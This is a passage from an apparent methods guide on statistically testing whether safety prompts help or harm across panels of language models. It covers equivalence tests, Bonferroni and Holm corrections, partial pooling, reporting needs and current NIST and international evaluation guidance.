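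If effects within 5 points of zero count as negligible, a model passes the test for a negligible effect only when its whole 90% interval lies within that range. Model F has an estimated effect of −1 and an interval of −1 ± 1.645 × 4, or −7.6 to +5.6, so its effect is neither significant nor demonstrably negligible. No model in the example could pass, because even an estimate of zero would have an interval of ±6.6. An 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero requires a standard error of about 1.7 points, which takes roughly 5.5 times as much data.

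An average can pass an equivalence test while individual models fail it badly. Gringras found one of his scaffolds equivalent to no scaffold, on average, at his preregistered margin, and he called that result misleading. In his corrected paper, which leaves out Gemini, the map-reduce scaffold's average effect on sycophancy was +0.4 points over the other five models. With a standard error of 3 points for each model, the 90% interval for that average runs from −1.8 to +2.6, which would pass at a margin of 3 points even though Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

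A team that wants to call a prompt harmless in every model on its panel has to test every model. The claim fails if any one model fails, so the team can run each test at the usual 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons. However, requiring every model to pass lowers the statistical power. If each of eight models has an independent 80% chance of passing, all eight will pass only 17% of the time.

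Side effects usually matter in only one direction. If a developer can accept an increase of up to 2 points in refusals of harmless requests, the upper end of the 90% interval needs to be below +2, and the lower end doesn't matter.

### Testing 20 models one by one

Suppose a prompt has no effect on any of 20 models. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that searches the results will probably find a model that the prompt seems to help or harm.

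The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each *p*-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Holm's version compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. All three require more data for the same power. With 20 tests, Bonferroni needs about 1.9 times as many scenarios. Comparing the models with each other requires a larger correction, because 20 models form 190 pairs.

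Corrections also make real harm easier to miss, so a safety team should be reluctant to use them. If a prompt raises one model's unsafe rate by 10 points and the standard error is 4 points, an uncorrected test has a 71% chance of detecting the increase, but a Bonferroni correction for 20 models lowers that chance to 30%.

Partial pooling is another way to handle the same problem. In the eight-model example, Model D's effect of −8 has a *p*-value of 0.046, which is not significant after any of the three corrections. Partial pooling gives an estimate of −8.1, with an interval of −15.5 to −0.7, which excludes zero. The results differ because a correction guards against the possibility that the prompt has no effect on any model, whereas partial pooling uses the other models' results, which suggest that an improvement of this size is ordinary. Its interval assumes that the effects are roughly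 normally distributed across models.

The choice depends on what the team plans to claim:

- A correction suits a claim that singles out particular models as affected, when a false alarm would be costly and the team can't collect more data.
- Partial pooling suits a table that gives the best estimate for every model.
- A confirmatory rerun suits a surprising result, especially apparent harm. The team leaves the first round uncorrected, so that it misses less, and then tests the flagged models again on new scenarios.

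Among 20 models that the prompt doesn't affect, the first round would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms for harm. Each false alarm has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the rerun, so the chance that any survives is about 1%. The report should give the results of both rounds but base its estimate of the harm on the second, because the models in the rerun were selected for their bad results in the first.

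### What different readers need

A company that runs Model D needs that model's unsafe rate with and without the prompt, the prompt's effect on it before and after pooling, and the change in how often it refuses harmless requests. If the company's model isn't on the panel, the prediction interval is so wide that it is mainly useful as a reason to test the prompt on that model.

The results a company needs also depend on how it uses the model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person checks the model's work, from automation, in which the model acts alone. It argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for augmentation but inadequate for automation. A company that lets an agent delete files unsupervised therefore needs the results for the worst scenarios and the severity of each failure, because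 an average counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database.

A standards body writes one rule for many models, so it needs to know how much a prompt's effect varies between models and how bad the worst case could be. The worst result on the panel, +6, is a poor guide to both. It is partly due to chance, and partial pooling lowers it to +4.4. But a rule could apply to 50 models, and the expected worst effect among 50 is about +17 if the effects are normally distributed, or about +9 if the models fall into two groups. Either figure is a reason to require companies to test a prompt rather than require them all to use it.

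Researchers who want to know why a prompt works need transcripts and more detailed results than an average, such as the effects under each control prompt and in groups of models named in advance. The Princeton researchers had a language model check agents' full transcripts from a simulated customer-service test against a list of rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't reveal.

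### Existing guidance

The closest thing to an official American standard is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it as a draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

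The draft still seems to be the current version. *Best Practice* (2026), a July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises ten governments and their AI institutes, links to the draft. NIST's list of updates from early December includes no final version, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the draft too.

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST asks evaluators in its draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST also suggests publishing results for individual test items and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add the variation between runs, worst-case results and the severity of failures. They had run 14 models more than 500 times in total and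 found that overall reliability, a combination of consistency, robustness and predictability, had improved much less than accuracy.

Most of this guidance carries over to safety prompts, though it was not written for them. The draft focuses on what models can do, and the network's guide excludes refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Under the guide's one directly relevant rule, evaluators who want a model's best performance may adapt the prompt to each model, but those who want to know whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model should hold prompts and settings constant.

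Two shorter lists come from members of the same network. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* calls for uncertainty estimates, a separate description of each evaluation, and headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The members did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian innovation ministry, adds conflicts of interest and a discussion of what to withhold. Neither list includes the variation in an effect between models, so a team could follow both and still publish the poor summary above.

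A safety-prompt report should give a confidence interval for the effect itself, not just one for each condition. ISED suggests that two models with overlapping intervals may not really differ, but this test is misleading because the intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. For example, if one model scores 83% on 1,000 questions and another scores 87%, their intervals overlap, running from 80.7% to 85.3% and from 84.9% to 89.1%. The interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points even if the models answered different questions, and it would usually be narrower if they answered the same ones.

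Some researchers doubt that more statistical reporting helps. One commenter on *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argued that error bars create "a facade of rigor" because they leave out systematic errors, which are often larger. Jessica, who wrote the post, agreed that statistics can give false reassurance, but asked what else would restrain exaggerated claims. Another commenter called the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, "ridiculously detailed", but accepted that a good checklist can be useful.

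The objection about systematic errors is right about any report that offers only a confidence interval, so the report should also include the judge's agreement with people under each prompt, the exact control text and the raw responses. If a team has time to report only a few items beyond the average, the best choices are the effect in each model and the raw responses, because readers can calculate τ, the prediction interval and most of the other figures from them.
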